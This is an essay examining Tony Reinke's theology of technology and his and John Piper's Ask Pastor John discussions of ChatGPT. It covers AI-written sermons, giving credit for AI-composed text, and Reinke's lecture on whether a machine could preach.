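# Tony Reinke on ChatGPT and generative AI: his work at Desiring God since 2022

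## Tony Reinke and his theology of technology

Tony Reinke is an American evangelical writer who has worked since the mid-2010s on how Christians should live with digital technology. He trained as a journalist and converted at 22. In 2012 he joined Desiring God, an online teaching ministry that publishes articles, sermons and podcasts. The ministry's *Tony Reinke Profile* gives his title as Senior Teacher and Lead Curator. Its founder, John Piper, was pastor of Bethlehem Baptist Church in Minneapolis for thirty-three years and, according to Penguin Random House's *John Piper*, has written more than fifty books. Reinke created and hosts the ministry's podcast Ask Pastor John, in which he puts listeners' questions to Piper. By the ministry's count, people have played the episodes nearly 400 million times.

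Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound in response to a request. ChatGPT, which the company OpenAI released on November 30, 2022, brought it to the general public. A user types a question or an instruction, and the program writes a reply by continuing patterns it has picked up from a very large body of existing text. Desiring God has published four main texts on the subject:

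- *John Piper on ChatGPT* (October 2023), episode 1985 of Ask Pastor John. Reinke introduces the topic and Piper answers.
- *Should I Use AI to Help Me Write Sermons?* (February 24, 2025), episode 2127. Reinke reads out questions from a pastor and a college-ministry leader, and Piper answers.
- *Authentic Preaching in the Age of AI* (2025), a lecture at Phoenix Seminary. Reinke speaks alone.
- *Where AI Fails* (April 16, 2026), another podcast episode. Reinke opens and closes it, and Piper gives the answer in between.

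Piper therefore makes most of the statements in the episodes about what AI can never do. He argues from Christian Hedonism, his teaching that people glorify God most when they are most satisfied in him. Reinke shares that teaching, but his thinking about AI starts from his view that God rules over invention, which he worked out before ChatGPT existed.

### Technology as applied technique

In *God, Technology, and the Christian Life* (2022), Reinke offers what he calls a biblical theology of technology, tracing human invention as a theme from Genesis to Revelation. He was still writing the book when Apple announced its M1 chip in November 2020. He discussed the same ideas again, this time in relation to AI, in a November 2023 interview with Joel Woodruff, president of the C.S. Lewis Institute. The institute broadcast the interview on February 9, 2024.

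In *The Impact of Technology on the Christian Life*, Reinke (2024) told Woodruff that technology is "applied technique", a skilled way of acting on God's creation to move it, change it or make it more beautiful. His favourite illustration is David and Goliath. He sees the duel as a fight between two technologists, one in plundered bronze armour and the other with a sling, while some Christians read it as faith against machinery. David turned down King Saul's armour because he had never practised with it, and at that range a sling in trained hands was the better weapon.

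The definition is so broad that it puts the hammer, the air conditioner and the spacecraft on one line of development, which makes it hard to treat any new machine as a new kind of thing. Reinke drew that conclusion about AI in January 2022, in Crossway's podcast interview *We're Thinking about Technology All Wrong*. Asked whether AI differs fundamentally from earlier technology, he said "Not necessarily", because it has predecessors. He then distinguished two meanings of "AI". The first was fast computers that find patterns in data, as in self-driving cars. The second, which he called science fiction, was the "singularity", a moment when computers wake into a single consciousness and take over everything, including "the podcast answering".

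This forecast dated quickly. By February 2025 ChatGPT had written an answer in Piper's style that Piper thought his listeners would have taken for his own, and this had not required a conscious machine. The error suggests a weakness in the method, since a person who classifies each machine by its predecessors can miss what is new about it, but it does not refute the claim that AI developed from earlier technologies.

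### Inventors in the Bible

In Genesis 4, Cain murders his brother Abel, and God marks Cain to protect him from being killed in turn. Reinke says God did this to guard Cain's family line, which would include the founders of livestock breeding, music and metalworking. He concludes that God brings whole industries into the world through people who reject him. A Christian therefore has no good reason to trust or distrust an app based on whether its maker is a believer.

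The conclusion seems stronger than the exegesis. The mark and the inventors appear in the same chapter of Genesis, but the text never gives one as the reason for the other. Andrew Wilson, in Christianity Today (2025), reads these verses with the opposite emphasis. He counts six innovations (cities, tents, livestock farming, musical instruments, bronze and iron) and observes that technology enters the Bible with "a dark side", right after the first murder.

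Reinke thinks most Christians go first to the Tower of Babel, where God confuses the builders' languages and scatters them, and that they misread it as God losing patience with human engineering. He theorizes that the builders used waterproof tar because they expected a second flood and wanted to survive it. In his view, God opposed their plan to save themselves without him, and the scattering gave the world thousands of cities instead of one. Noah had also used tar, on the ark. Collin Prather, a data scientist who reviewed the book for Christianity Today (2023), sees this pairing as one of its main themes, in which the same material served opposite motives and God controlled both the ark and the tower.

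Reinke calls Isaiah 54:16 the most "mind rattling" verse in the Bible on technology. In it God declares that he created the smith who forges weapons and also "the ravager to destroy". Crossway's *Innovation Exists by God's Design*, an extract from the book, gives Reinke's fullest reading. He stresses that the Old Testament uses this verse's Hebrew verb for "create" only for acts of God, and he applies this to the present: "God created Elon Musk to be Elon Musk." In his argument, God uses Musk whether Musk works for money or for humanity. The next line of Isaiah, though, promises God's people that no weapon forged against them will succeed. In context, then, the verse comforts people who face weapons they did not make, and it doesn't advise smiths on what to forge.

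Reinke draws his warning from Psalm 20, which contrasts people who trust in chariots and horses with those who trust in God. An American with an insulated house, a hospital five minutes away and an army to protect him may feel no need for God. Reinke calls this modern trust in technology the "Gospel of Technology", a phrase Prather counts among the book's best contributions.

### Chatbots, providence and transhumanism

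Proverbs 16:1 assigns plans to the human heart and "the answer of the tongue" to God. In the Phoenix lecture Reinke extends the proverb to all talk, all Google searches and all AI chatbots, so that "every output is divinely governed by God." He spends only a few sentences on the step from a tongue to a machine, but the book provides a basis for it in the doctrine of concurrence, which holds that God is the primary but remote cause of every human action and people are the near cause. The near causes of a chatbot's reply are the user who typed the request, the engineers who trained the program and the writers whose text it learned from. If God governs all of them, he governs the reply. The proverb adds little to this argument, because anyone who already believes that God governs everything will grant the point about chatbots, and others are unlikely to reach it from a verse about speech.

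The doctrine gives nobody a reason to believe what a chatbot writes, because it applies to an invented Bible reference as fully as to a correct one, just as it applies to a human lie. Reinke uses it to calm fear. Plasterer (2024) reports in *Technology in the Light of Providence* that Reinke ended the Woodruff interview by saying that technology has made people more vulnerable than its pioneers expected, through identity theft and nuclear weapons for instance, but that they can rest in a God who is able to govern it.

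Reinke is much harsher about the origins of AI than about invention in general. He told Woodruff that the whole technology "is built from a transhumanistic worldview". Transhumanism aims to use technology to surpass the limits of the human body and mind. Reinke means its most extreme form, in which a person simply is a consciousness, the body is disposable, and a mind made faster by computers might one day live for ever in the cloud. He attributes this view to Musk and says that C.S. Lewis anticipated it in his novel *That Hideous Strength*. In response, he points to the bodily events of a Christian life, from birth and baptism to the Lord's table and the resurrection. He also says that "transgenderism" comes out of the same ideology, but he doesn't argue for the connection.

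"Built from" is too strong. Some of AI's backers do hope to outlive their bodies, but the field has a more ordinary history. Christ Over All's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an evangelical essay that draws on Reinke's book, traces it from Alan Turing's question in 1950 whether machines can think, through decades of rule-based programs and a collapse in funding in 1974, to methods that learn from examples. None of those steps requires belief in a mind that can leave its body. If Reinke is right about Genesis 4, the makers' beliefs would not be grounds for condemning the tool anyway. His charge makes better sense as a warning to users. He says AI will shape what people think a human being is "if you're not careful", and someone who spends all day with a fluent, bodiless program could well start to think of himself as a slower version of it.

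Despite that warning, Reinke does not call for abstaining from AI. In the same interview he expects it to benefit personal productivity, medicine, law and national defence. He complains that churches have treated rejecting technology as the holier choice for about a hundred years, since the First World War showed how many people inventions could kill. He calls this Luddism, after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, and traces it to the idea that creation is a garden to look at but not touch. His counterexample is electricity, which he says God put in the lightning. When Benjamin Franklin proposed to harness it, Christians argued over whether anyone should. "I'm not a Luddite," Reinke told his Phoenix audience in 2025. He also considers refusal ungrateful. In January 2022 he told Crossway that he worried less about AI taking people's jobs than about people's hearts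 being too dull to see God's generosity in the thousands of devices they already use.

Samuel James, another evangelical writer on technology and culture, is much less cheerful about technology. He and Reinke appeared together on the podcast *Life and Books and Everything* on April 27, 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. Clearly Reformed's summary of the episode, *Technology Is Neither Good, nor Bad, nor Neutral* (2023), describes Reinke as a techno-optimist and James as "more of a techno-pessimist", then suggests that "realist" might suit James better. It also reports that both see technology as a possible gift from God and as something that can reshape people in harmful ways. The labels probably exaggerate their disagreement, because Reinke's optimism is about "the God who governs every square inch of Silicon Valley" and not about the people who work there. Their starting assumptions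 still differ, which matters most when a tool is new. An optimist will tend to try a chatbot and watch for harm, while a pessimist will first want to know what it does to its users.

### Does God's rule help anyone refuse?

Suppose the elders of a church must decide whether to adopt a chatbot that answers members' questions about the Bible. In Reinke's view, God governs the invention of the chatbot and would equally govern a vote to reject it, so God's governance is not a reason to prefer either choice. Belief in that governance can remove one bad reason for refusing, the fear that the chatbot is outside God's control, and in places Reinke uses it only for this purpose. He describes this fear as an obstacle that Christians have to overcome before they can thank God for the inventions they use every day.

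His best reply is that God can govern a thing without approving every use of it. In the extract on Isaiah, Reinke writes that God governs good directly and evil indirectly, and that people stay accountable for their decisions and their sins. His decisive example is the crucifixion, in which Roman soldiers used metalwork and a technique of torture on Christ. Reinke regards this as the most sinful use of technology ever, yet one that God turned to good. If he is right, the fact that God governs a technology does not show that we may use it. I find no flaw in the reply as a defence of the doctrine, but it means that guidance about which tools to refuse has to come from somewhere else.

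In the book, that guidance comes largely from gratitude. Kenneth McMullen of Reformed Theological Seminary, in a mostly favourable review, quotes Reinke's test of whether a person can, in good conscience, thank God for an innovation. The test settles some cases, since a pastor can hardly thank God for a sermon he means to pass off as his own. But it depends on him already knowing that this is wrong, and people sincerely thank God for many doubtful things.

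Ty Clark, who works at a technology company and calls himself a "hopeful pessimist", is more critical in his review of the book for Reformation21. He mainly objects that Reinke confines ethics to the use of a technology, which puts all the responsibility on users and none on the people who discover or develop it. He quotes Reinke's claim that if God had not wanted people to find something, "he simply didn't code it into the pattern of his creation." That claim is hard to reconcile with the reply about governing and approving. Reformed theologians commonly distinguish what God ordains from what he commands. Since the pattern of creation also included the materials for a cross, Reinke's claim is defensible only if it refers to what God ordains.

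Clark overstates one point, because Reinke does hold makers accountable for their sins. But the book gives makers no way to tell which projects would be sinful. When his Crossway interviewer asked whether some ways of putting creation together are wrong in themselves, Reinke answered with Babel and the cross, both cases of sinful use. Yet, as McMullen points out, Reinke writes that every technology "comes with certain biases and tendencies". If so, the morality of a technology must depend partly on its design. This matters in practice for a chatbot, because its developers choose much of what it learns and how it answers.

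In the book, Reinke describes nine limits on invention, but these are limits that God imposes, not rules for people to apply. One is commercial failure. He told Woodruff that 95 percent of Silicon Valley start-ups fail within five years and that about 97 percent of American patents never earn a profit. If those figures are correct, the market filters out inventions that don't sell, but a harmful product can sell very well. Reinke's example of cultural disagreement is more useful here. He says that because God scattered the nations at Babel, one culture may welcome facial recognition while another forbids it, and he considers that tension healthy. On this account, God restrains a technology partly through the people who refuse it.

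David Winyard (2023), in *Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith*, shares Reinke's Reformed theology but asks what criteria Christians should use to choose technologies. He notes that Reinke praises the Amish for deciding deliberately which technologies to admit but does not say how other Christians should decide. He thinks this leaves the book open to an old criticism of Reformed thought, that it makes believers less than fully responsible for the results of their actions. He also grants that no other Christian author has drawn clear lines between good and evil in technology. The Christ Over All essay shows where a sympathetic reader might look for such lines. Like Reinke, it begins from Isaiah 54:16 and God's oversight of innovation, but it bases its limits on AI on the teaching that God made human beings in his image. It concludes that people must not hand over to a machine their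 calling to lead, mentor, parent or shepherd.

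## What AI lacks, and when its words may be used: the Ask Pastor John episodes

Piper, like the Christ Over All essay, identifies AI's limits by considering what God made people to do. Across three episodes of Ask Pastor John, he describes what a machine will never have and gives listeners a rule for when they may present its words. In the 2023 episode, Reinke's framing largely determined which question Piper answered.

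### A simulated Piper, October 2023

Reinke opened *John Piper on ChatGPT* by describing a tweet he had asked ChatGPT to write, in Piper's voice, about artificial intelligence and Christian joy. It produced two sentences: AI may bring convenience but not true joy, and only Christ can satisfy the heart's deepest longings. In Desiring God's transcript, Reinke calls the connections simplistic but admits that the tweet sounds like Piper. He searched Google for the second sentence, didn't find it in Piper's works or anyone else's, and called it "an original sentence, which is wild."

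The search result is less significant than his surprise suggests, because most sentences of that length have never appeared before and this one expresses the main theme of Piper's teaching. Still, ChatGPT composed the sentence rather than copying it, which creates a problem of attribution, since Piper would agree with it but never said it.

Reinke was more worried about what would follow. Piper's ministry had produced "one massive dataset, to put it crudely", and Reinke expected people to ask a program what Piper might say about an ethical dilemma or a Bible text instead of going to the podcast, the sermons or the books. The reply might one day come in Piper's own voice or as a video of him talking. A writer in Christianity Today (2023) had anticipated part of this in January, and saw no reason why ChatGPT couldn't write a sermon in the style of Charles Spurgeon, Piper or Joel Osteen.

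Reinke asked Piper how people should view Piper's legacy of works once they could consult a computer-generated Piper. He set the legal issues aside and asked Piper to assume that the imitation would represent his views fairly accurately. This assumption made the question harder, because Piper could not answer that the imitation would misrepresent him.

Piper had seen a little of what the program could do. A colleague at Bethlehem College & Seminary, where Piper is chancellor, had circulated a four-hundred-word ChatGPT essay on Augustine's view of disordered love, and Piper supposed that it would pass in a typical university literature class. He also knew that people were already producing fake Piper quotations and voices. But he took his answer from Christian Hedonism. God created the world so that people would both understand him truly and rejoice in him, and either half is flawed without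 the other. Right ideas without joy are "barren, mechanical", even in a human mind, and joy without right ideas is like froth on a drink. Piper concluded that ChatGPT is "quadruply cut off" from what God intended intelligence to do:

- It has a kind of intelligence but no affections, the heart's responses to God.
- Its intelligence comes from a machine and not from a heart.
- Its causes are all natural, whereas a heart that glorifies God is a new creation, which the Holy Spirit brings into being.
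- It can rise no higher than fallen human nature. It can assemble facts about the world but cannot see the glory of God in them.

These points are steps in a single argument. Affections belong to a heart, and only a heart that the Spirit has remade can feel them toward God or see his glory. The later steps also apply to people. Piper recognises this when he compares ChatGPT's defect to that of a "natural man", meaning anyone without this new birth. An unbelieving scholar therefore has much the same defect as ChatGPT, except that the scholar may yet be converted. Piper is happy for Christians to consult dictionaries and encyclopedias, whoever wrote them, so this defect can't by itself make a source unfit to use.

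When Reinke asked Piper about his legacy, Piper replied that he would like people to view his works as the fruit of a "finite, and fallible, and imperfect" mind and heart that God had touched. That explains why someone might value the real Piper as a witness, but it doesn't settle whether a simulated Piper is acceptable. An accurate summary could satisfy a reader who only wants to know what Piper has taught about a subject, but if the reader asks what he *would* say about a case he has never discussed, the answer is a guess attributed to him.

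In *How Should We Think About AI?*, a columnist for the Canadian branch of The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical network, is torn over the same idea. The marketing specialist Guy Kawasaki has a bot on his website that answers questions from his writings. The columnist found that it worked fairly well and imagined one that drew on all of Piper's books and the whole Desiring God site: "I love the idea, and I'm equally concerned by the idea too." The columnist's reasons for concern include that AI can't worship, pray or understand a congregation, and that it will shape its users in ways nobody yet understands. Only the worry about users counts for much against a reference tool, which doesn't need to worship, pray or understand a congregation to be useful.

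### Information and composition, February 2025

Piper developed his claim about affections in 2024 at Sing!, a conference on worship in Nashville. In Desiring God's *Doctrine Fails Without Delight*, the text of that message, he quotes a definition of AI that lists learning, problem solving, creativity and autonomy but not emotion, and asks why nobody talks about "Artificial Emotion". He answers that people don't mind when a machine thinks because thinking is a means to something else, whereas genuine emotion is an end in itself. If someone gives thanks while calculating the chances of another gift, he argues, that isn't thankfulness. He says a hiker who stands in front of Mount Elbert in Colorado, writes down its height and snow cover, and holds up the pad as a tribute is a computer and not a worshipper.

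The gap in the definition is weak evidence, because researchers have worked since the 1990s on machines that recognise and imitate emotion. But Piper's argument doesn't depend on that gap, because a machine that imitates joy doesn't rejoice, even though one that imitates arithmetic still does the sum.

Reinke recalled this message when he introduced *Should I Use AI to Help Me Write Sermons?*, then read out two emails. In one, an anonymous pastor asked whether he could use ChatGPT or Google's Gemini to help draft a sermon, youth lesson or Bible study if he reviewed and adjusted the result and checked it against the Bible. In the other, a college-ministry leader who found writing frustrating wanted to use AI to turn true facts into a newsletter for supporters, but feared this might mislead them.

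To prepare, Piper asked ChatGPT for an eight-hundred-word answer, in his theology and style, on the dangers of a pastor using AI. Five seconds later he had 857 words. The essay listed five dangers: disconnection from God, impersonal ministry, loss of theological integrity, ethical compromise and making an idol of efficiency. It quoted the Bible, as he would have done, and closed with a call for discernment. In Desiring God's transcript he calls it "excellent, unbelievable" and says that if he were reading it aloud, neither Reinke nor the listeners would know that he hadn't written it.

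Nobody tested that, because Piper only summarised the essay. Honesty may have come under "ethical compromise", but none of the headings in his summary mentions joy in God or the biblical requirement that a pastor be able to teach, and Piper relied on both in the episode. This matters for Reinke's question about a simulated Piper because, going by the headings, a listener would have recognised the voice but not heard much of Piper's argument.

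Piper then divides what ChatGPT does into information and composition. He sees nothing new in asking it for information, such as the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, since people have always got help from others to know things. He does find it new that ChatGPT will write a two-thousand-word sermon on the prodigal son in the style of John Calvin, R.C. Sproul or Piper himself. He says Christians may use AI for information, "even for inspiration", as they use commentaries, songs and poetry, but should not use it for composition "unless you're going to give credit for it."

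His own example blurs the line between information and composition. He imagines asking ChatGPT for a hundred-word paragraph on Parkinson's, which the program has to compose. The paragraph counts as information because the person only wants to learn the symptoms, but it would become composition if that person printed it under his own name. So the rule concerns how people use the words, regardless of how the program produced them. "Inspiration" is vaguer. A sermon outline isn't finished prose, yet Piper says that services which supply pastors with outlines and illustrations have appalled him "all the way along". The distinction between information and composition therefore doesn't settle whether a pastor may get an outline from ChatGPT.

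Piper told the ministry leader not to use ChatGPT for the newsletter without a clear notice at the top that ChatGPT created it. He said of such a notice, "That's honest, and your supporters won't like it." Without it, even accurate updates would mislead supporters about the writer, because they assume that the person who signed a personal letter took the trouble to write it. Piper holds that Christians must not cause others to think untrue things about them or to have feelings about them that are not appropriate, and he says it would have been "wicked" to read out the 857-word essay as his own. He adds that even the secular *Chicago Manual of Style*, a guide for writers and editors, explains how to credit ChatGPT.

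Piper was harsher about the pastor's plan to check and adjust an AI draft. "Frankly, I'm appalled at the thought," he said, citing 1 Timothy 3:2, which requires a church leader to be *didaktikos*, able to teach. Piper takes this to mean that a pastor can read a passage, understand the reality it deals with, feel the emotions it is meant to stir, explain it clearly, and illustrate and apply it. He said a man without that gift "should not be a pastor," and that one who uses an AI draft anyway had better tell his people that artificial intelligence "has composed the word of God for you this morning."

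The Christian Post's *John Piper ‘appalled’ by pastors using AI to write sermons* presents that last remark as an exception that lets pastors use an AI draft if they credit ChatGPT. The remark sounds more like a dare, because few pastors would be willing to say that sentence from a pulpit, and saying it would not show that they could teach.

### Enjoying God, April 2026

The listener's question in *Where AI Fails* was about emotions in the Christian life, not AI. Daniel, from Richmond, Virginia, had a friend who thought emotions were unimportant, and Daniel had answered him with Psalm 73, in which the psalmist desires nothing on earth besides God. Reinke introduced the question by asking whether AI would replace everyone and make human lives pointless. He answered no, because machines will not outdo people at everything, "especially not the most important part of you." Piper then offered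 what he called a new argument for the importance of emotions, too recent to be in any of his books.

In Desiring God's transcript, Piper says that anyone who believes reasoning or language is the essence of being human is "in trouble", because a machine can now think and speak better than they can. He thinks his own life would be close to disintegrating if he believed this. He believes instead that humans are unique because their souls can "see and savor the glory of Jesus." He bases this on God's purpose in making people. In Matthew 25:21 a master welcomes his faithful servant into his joy, which Piper reads as a promise that people will share God's delight in himself. If that is the goal and reasoning is only a means to it, as he argued at Sing!, then a machine that reasons better than people has not taken over their purpose.

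"Uniqueness" needs some qualification, because Christians traditionally believe that angels worship God too. Piper has identified what separates people from machines, but not from angels. He also said in 2023 that only someone with a new heart can rejoice in God for who he really is. If that joy were the essence of humanity, unbelievers would be less than human. He avoids this implication by speaking of a capacity, provided he means that everyone has a soul that God could awaken.

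Piper distinguishes these affections from trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach. Unlike Reinke's reply to transhumanism, his defence of human beings therefore doesn't depend on the body. He says a chatbot lacks a soul that can enjoy God, so giving it a body would not weaken his case.

Better AI would not weaken Piper's claim either. The hosts of the Christian technology podcast What Would Jesus Tech announced in April 2026 that he had "seemingly changed his views on AI", but in these episodes he changed his estimate of the machines, not his conclusion about joy in God. He thought ChatGPT's work worth a passing grade in 2023 and excellent in 2025, and by 2026 he granted that a machine could think and speak better than he could. Reinke's 2022 remark about the singularity was a forecast of what computers would do, but Piper's claim is about what they are, so no performance could refute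 it. For the same reason, it is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already believe in the soul and the new birth.

Klett (2026), in *John Piper warns AI can think but never ‘delight in God’*, reported the episode together with a November 2025 survey by the research firm Barna. Of about 1,500 American adults, 30 percent agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's. Among Generation Z and millennials, about 40 percent agreed. The survey measured trust rather than use, but it makes Reinke's 2023 prediction about people consulting a program look reasonable. Piper's argument does not address these respondents' view, because they could accept that a chatbot will never love God and still think its advice is sound.

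In the second half of the episode, Piper turns from AI and argues from nine New Testament texts that Christians cannot suffer as they should without joy in God. Reinke's closing words, quoted here from an automatic transcript of Ask Pastor John, connect the two halves. Without deep emotions "forged in the path of suffering", he says, "we humans lose our core identity", along with "something that no bot can replace authentically, our worship." He then asks how Christians can avoid becoming "robots in our Bible reading". Piper had made the same point in 2023, saying that correct ideas without joy are artificial even in a human mind.

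### What rules out an AI draft

Piper gives three separate reasons against presenting AI's words: a machine cannot worship, passing off its words deceives people, and a pastor must himself be able to teach. These reasons are easy to confuse. Trevin Wax, in a column for The Gospel Coalition, relies mainly on worship, arguing that a sermon from a robot leaves out "the heart". He doubts that warnings about losing skills will restrain pastors for long, since they already use so many other tools. He also reports that Piper thinks it wicked to have a robot write the first draft, but Piper used that word for reading AI text as one's own. Piper said he was appalled by the idea of AI writing first drafts because a pastor must be able to teach.

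Piper made the worship argument most publicly in April 2025, at The Gospel Coalition's national conference in Indianapolis. He had asked ChatGPT for a thirty-second prayer "in the spirit and theology of D.A. Carson", a New Testament scholar, and it wrote one in three seconds. The prayer, which he prints in Desiring God's *Why Did God Choose You?*, praises God for lavishing grace on sinners through the blood of his Son, and asks that their lives be "vessels of praise". "Is that praise? It is not," Piper said, and quoted Jesus on people who honour God with their lips while their hearts are far from him. According to AM 1380 The Answer's *John Piper Reads Prayer Written by AI, Then Asks*, a chorus of "amens" followed the prayer, although Piper had told the audience beforehand that it came from ChatGPT. People laughed when he said "That's a machine."

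ChatGPT wasn't praising God, but some of the people who said amen may well have been, which complicates his point. The theologian Alastair Roberts takes up this problem in Christianity Today's *The Real Problem with AI Prayers* (2025). He notes that Jesus warned his disciples against "empty phrases" and then taught them a prayer with fixed words. People who say the Lord's Prayer didn't write it, and it becomes theirs only as they meditate on it and mean it. Much spontaneous prayer, meanwhile, consists of clichés that a machine can easily match. Roberts doesn't recommend AI prayers, though. He fears that AI will encourage people to keep words outside themselves, as Socrates feared writing would, and he cares most that people absorb God's own words into their hearts.

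His account still allows someone to pray sincerely in words that an AI wrote. Piper had prayed in borrowed words a few minutes earlier, when he opened his message with a short prayer that took most of its phrases from Ephesians 1. He could reply that Paul meant those phrases when he wrote them. But the verse Piper quoted against the AI prayer is about the heart of the person speaking, and it doesn't require the writer to have felt the words. Similarly, if AI has no affections, it can't worship in the pulpit, but a pastor could still read an AI draft of a sermon, find that it moves him, and preach it with real joy. To justify forbidding the draft, Wax would have to show that such joy comes only from working on the text oneself.

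Disclosure answers the objection about deception, because a congregation that knows ChatGPT wrote the draft has no false belief about who wrote it. The Christian Post mentions AskCathy, a chatbot launched in 2024 to answer questions about the Episcopal Church, and its users know that they are consulting software. A labelled Piper bot wouldn't deceive people either, if the label made clear that its answers were guesses. Whether undisclosed AI use deceives people also depends on what they assume. Few voters think that a president writes every line of his speeches. If supporters came to expect AI in newsletters in the same way, an unlabelled one would mislead fewer of them, and Piper could change his verdict without giving up his principle.

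The requirement that a pastor be able to teach still applies if he admits that he didn't write his sermon, since the admission doesn't show that he could have written it. But the requirement is narrower than Piper's tone suggests. It doesn't apply to the newsletter, and it wouldn't clearly apply to a volunteer who leads a youth group. The requirement is also for an ability, which a gifted preacher doesn't lose by using a draft in one busy week. He would even need much of that ability to check the draft, because he has to understand the passage to see where ChatGPT has gone wrong.

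Piper partly closes this gap by calling teaching the pastor's "number-one job", which makes the gift something he has a duty to use. The theologian Brad East gives a fuller reason in *My latest*. He holds that studying Scripture is part of pastors' calling from God and "more than a means to an end", so nobody else can do it for them. On that view, even a flawless AI sermon would leave a pastor's work undone. But a pastor might study a passage all week, ask ChatGPT to turn his notes into prose, and say so from the pulpit. He would have deceived nobody and done his own studying. The only remaining objection would be that explaining the passage clearly is one of the abilities on Piper's list, and that the pastor had handed over the part of the job his congregation hears.

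## Whether a machine could preach: Reinke's 2025 lecture

Piper's questioners wanted help with part of a sermon. In the Phoenix lecture, "Authentic Preaching in the Age of AI", Reinke imagines a church that leaves the whole sermon to a machine.

### The Spurgeon hologram

Charles Spurgeon was a Baptist preacher in Victorian London whose sermons fill 63 volumes. Reinke imagines feeding all of them to a model, along with Spurgeon's commentaries, letters and notes, then adding a British-sounding voice and a lifelike hologram. He calls it the "Spurgeon AI Preaching Bot 2000" and proposes it for a new church that meets in a school gymnasium. The elders would choose a Bible text, a length and some current events to mention, then dim the lights and watch. In Desiring God's text of the lecture, Reinke says that the sermon would be as good as any Spurgeon preached, and that all the technology already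 exists. For listeners who doubt this, he cites the ChatGPT essay that had astonished Piper a month earlier.

Reinke also had a theological reason to expect AI to be accurate. Paul writes to Timothy about a pattern of sound words, and AI recognises patterns, so Reinke finds it unsurprising that AI is good at orthodoxy, or agreement with established Christian doctrine. This inference is hasty, because heresies have patterns too, but his argument doesn't depend on it. He grants the machine perfect recall of biblical truth, in any voice the user likes, and asks whether anyone still needs preachers. He therefore gives up the objection that AI makes mistakes, which is an objection better software could weaken anyway.

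Something a little like the hologram happened that September, after the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was killed. Jack Graham, pastor of Prestonwood Baptist Church in Texas, played his congregation about a minute of audio in a cloned version of Kirk's voice. He told them that AI had generated it, and they still gave it a standing ovation, though grief probably explains much of the applause and the clip was an illustration within a human preacher's sermon. *Charlie Kirk’s AI Resurrection Ushers in A New Era of Digital Grief* (Jenkins, 2025) reports that at least two other large churches played the clip that day.

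Reinke thinks the only way to answer whether a machine could preach is to ask what a preacher is. A writer in Christianity Today had made the same point in January 2023, arguing that the real issue was the nature of preaching, not technological possibility or leadership ethics.

### The prophet who eats a scroll

Reinke takes his answer from Ezekiel 2:1–3:11, where God sends the prophet to the exiled Israelites and warns him that they will refuse to listen. The Spirit sets Ezekiel on his feet. A hand holds out a scroll with "words of lamentation and mourning and woe" on both sides, and God tells him to eat it. Ezekiel eats it, and it tastes as sweet as honey. God then tells Ezekiel to hear all his words and receive them in his heart before he goes to speak.

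Reinke reads the meal as a picture of listening, in which the word goes in through the ear, reaches the heart and comes back out through the mouth. He finds the same image in Jeremiah, who ate God's words with joy, and in Revelation, where John eats a little scroll that turns his stomach bitter.

The reading is sound, because the passage itself interprets the scroll this way. But the passage is less relevant to writing sermons than a modern preacher might expect, since Ezekiel takes in and speaks words that God has already written. That hardly justifies a pastor in accepting a chatbot's draft uncritically, and Reinke quotes the Puritan William Greenhill, who told preachers to investigate other books but eat only the Bible. The passage requires a preacher to absorb Scripture, but it doesn't address who may help him put it into words afterwards.

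### Eight marks of authentic preaching

Reinke draws eight marks of authentic preaching from Ezekiel's commission. The first two are a lifelong diet of the Bible and an appetite for all of it, including the laments and genealogies. He means reading that changes the reader, which is more than the processing a language model has done on the whole Bible many times over. He tells seminarians that if AI is writing their papers or sermons, they are "failing by bypassing the very habits" they need. The fourth mark is application, which requires a preacher to apply a passage to himself before he applies it to anyone else. AI can suggest applications for nurses or teenagers without ever having been rebuked by a passage itself.

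The third mark, personality, concerns what the congregation sees. Reinke says God's message passes through the preacher's character and experience, so he isn't just a mailman, although the message's authority comes from God alone. A program can copy Spurgeon's manner without having lived any life. The fifth mark is that preaching shows a "spiritual war for the word". In Jesus's parable of the sower, the devil snatches the word away before it takes root, and Reinke says Satan doesn't fear orthodox AI outputs because he can snatch those too. The preacher shows his people someone who has fought to hold on to what he heard. The hologram fails most clearly on this fifth mark because it has never been tempted to let go of the word.

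The sixth and seventh marks are love for the congregation and affection for God's word. Paul wrote that a man with all knowledge but no love is nothing, and Reinke applies this to a pastor who has consulted the best bots all week. He adds that AI predicts what people want, whereas Ezekiel had to bring a message his hearers didn't want. The elders could set their hologram to preach severely, but there would be no risk to it in doing so.

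A bot can also damage the relationship between a pastor and his congregation even if it doesn't write the sermon. Justin Lester, a pastor in the San Francisco Bay Area, won't use AI to write sermons, but he has built an AI "twin" from almost two million of his own words. The Federalist's *If You’re Using AI To Replace Christian Discipleship, You’re A Bad Pastor* (2026) repeats a story from the New York Times in which Lester shook a young woman's hand after church, then watched her walk to her car and start chatting with the twin.

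The last mark is the power of the Holy Spirit. Reinke accepts that AI can "suggest and summarize and organize and edit content", but says that convicting and comforting people is the Spirit's work. His point is that the Spirit lives in the preacher and guides him as he speaks. He can't mean that God is unable to use a machine's words, since he also believes that God governs every chatbot's output.

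Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To preach is to speak God's word after taking it to heart, with love for God and the hearers, in the power of the Spirit.
2. A machine can produce orthodox words, but it has no heart to take them into, no love and no indwelling Spirit.
3. A machine's sermon is therefore not preaching, however good the words are.
4. Congregations need preaching as well as orthodox words, because they need a living example of how to receive what God says.
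5. Congregations therefore still need preachers.

The first three steps are close to a definition, and anyone who accepts it will agree about machines without needing the hologram. The fourth step matters more in practice. Without it, a church could grant that the hologram doesn't preach and still prefer its sermons to those of a dull pastor. Reinke supports this step mainly with the fifth mark. That support seems plausible for a pastor whom people know during the week, but is less convincing for a preacher they see only on a distant stage.

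### A ten-hour week

Reinke estimates that he spends about 30 percent of his sermon preparation understanding the text and the other 70 percent digesting it, feeling it, putting it into his own words, working out what it means for him and his audience, and finding illustrations and applications.

AI could most safely shorten the three hours, for example by explaining a Greek verb or summarising several commentaries on a verse. A technologist writing for The Gospel Coalition in 2025 estimated that asking an AI instead of leafing through reference books saved him five to ten minutes in an hour of personal study. At that rate, Reinke's three hours would shrink by 15 to 30 minutes. A better tool might save two hours, but the pastor would still have to read enough to notice its mistakes. Of the seven hours, the search for an illustration looks easiest to cut. Most of the rest can't be hurried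 without defeating its purpose, which is to change the preacher, and a finished page doesn't show whether he has changed.

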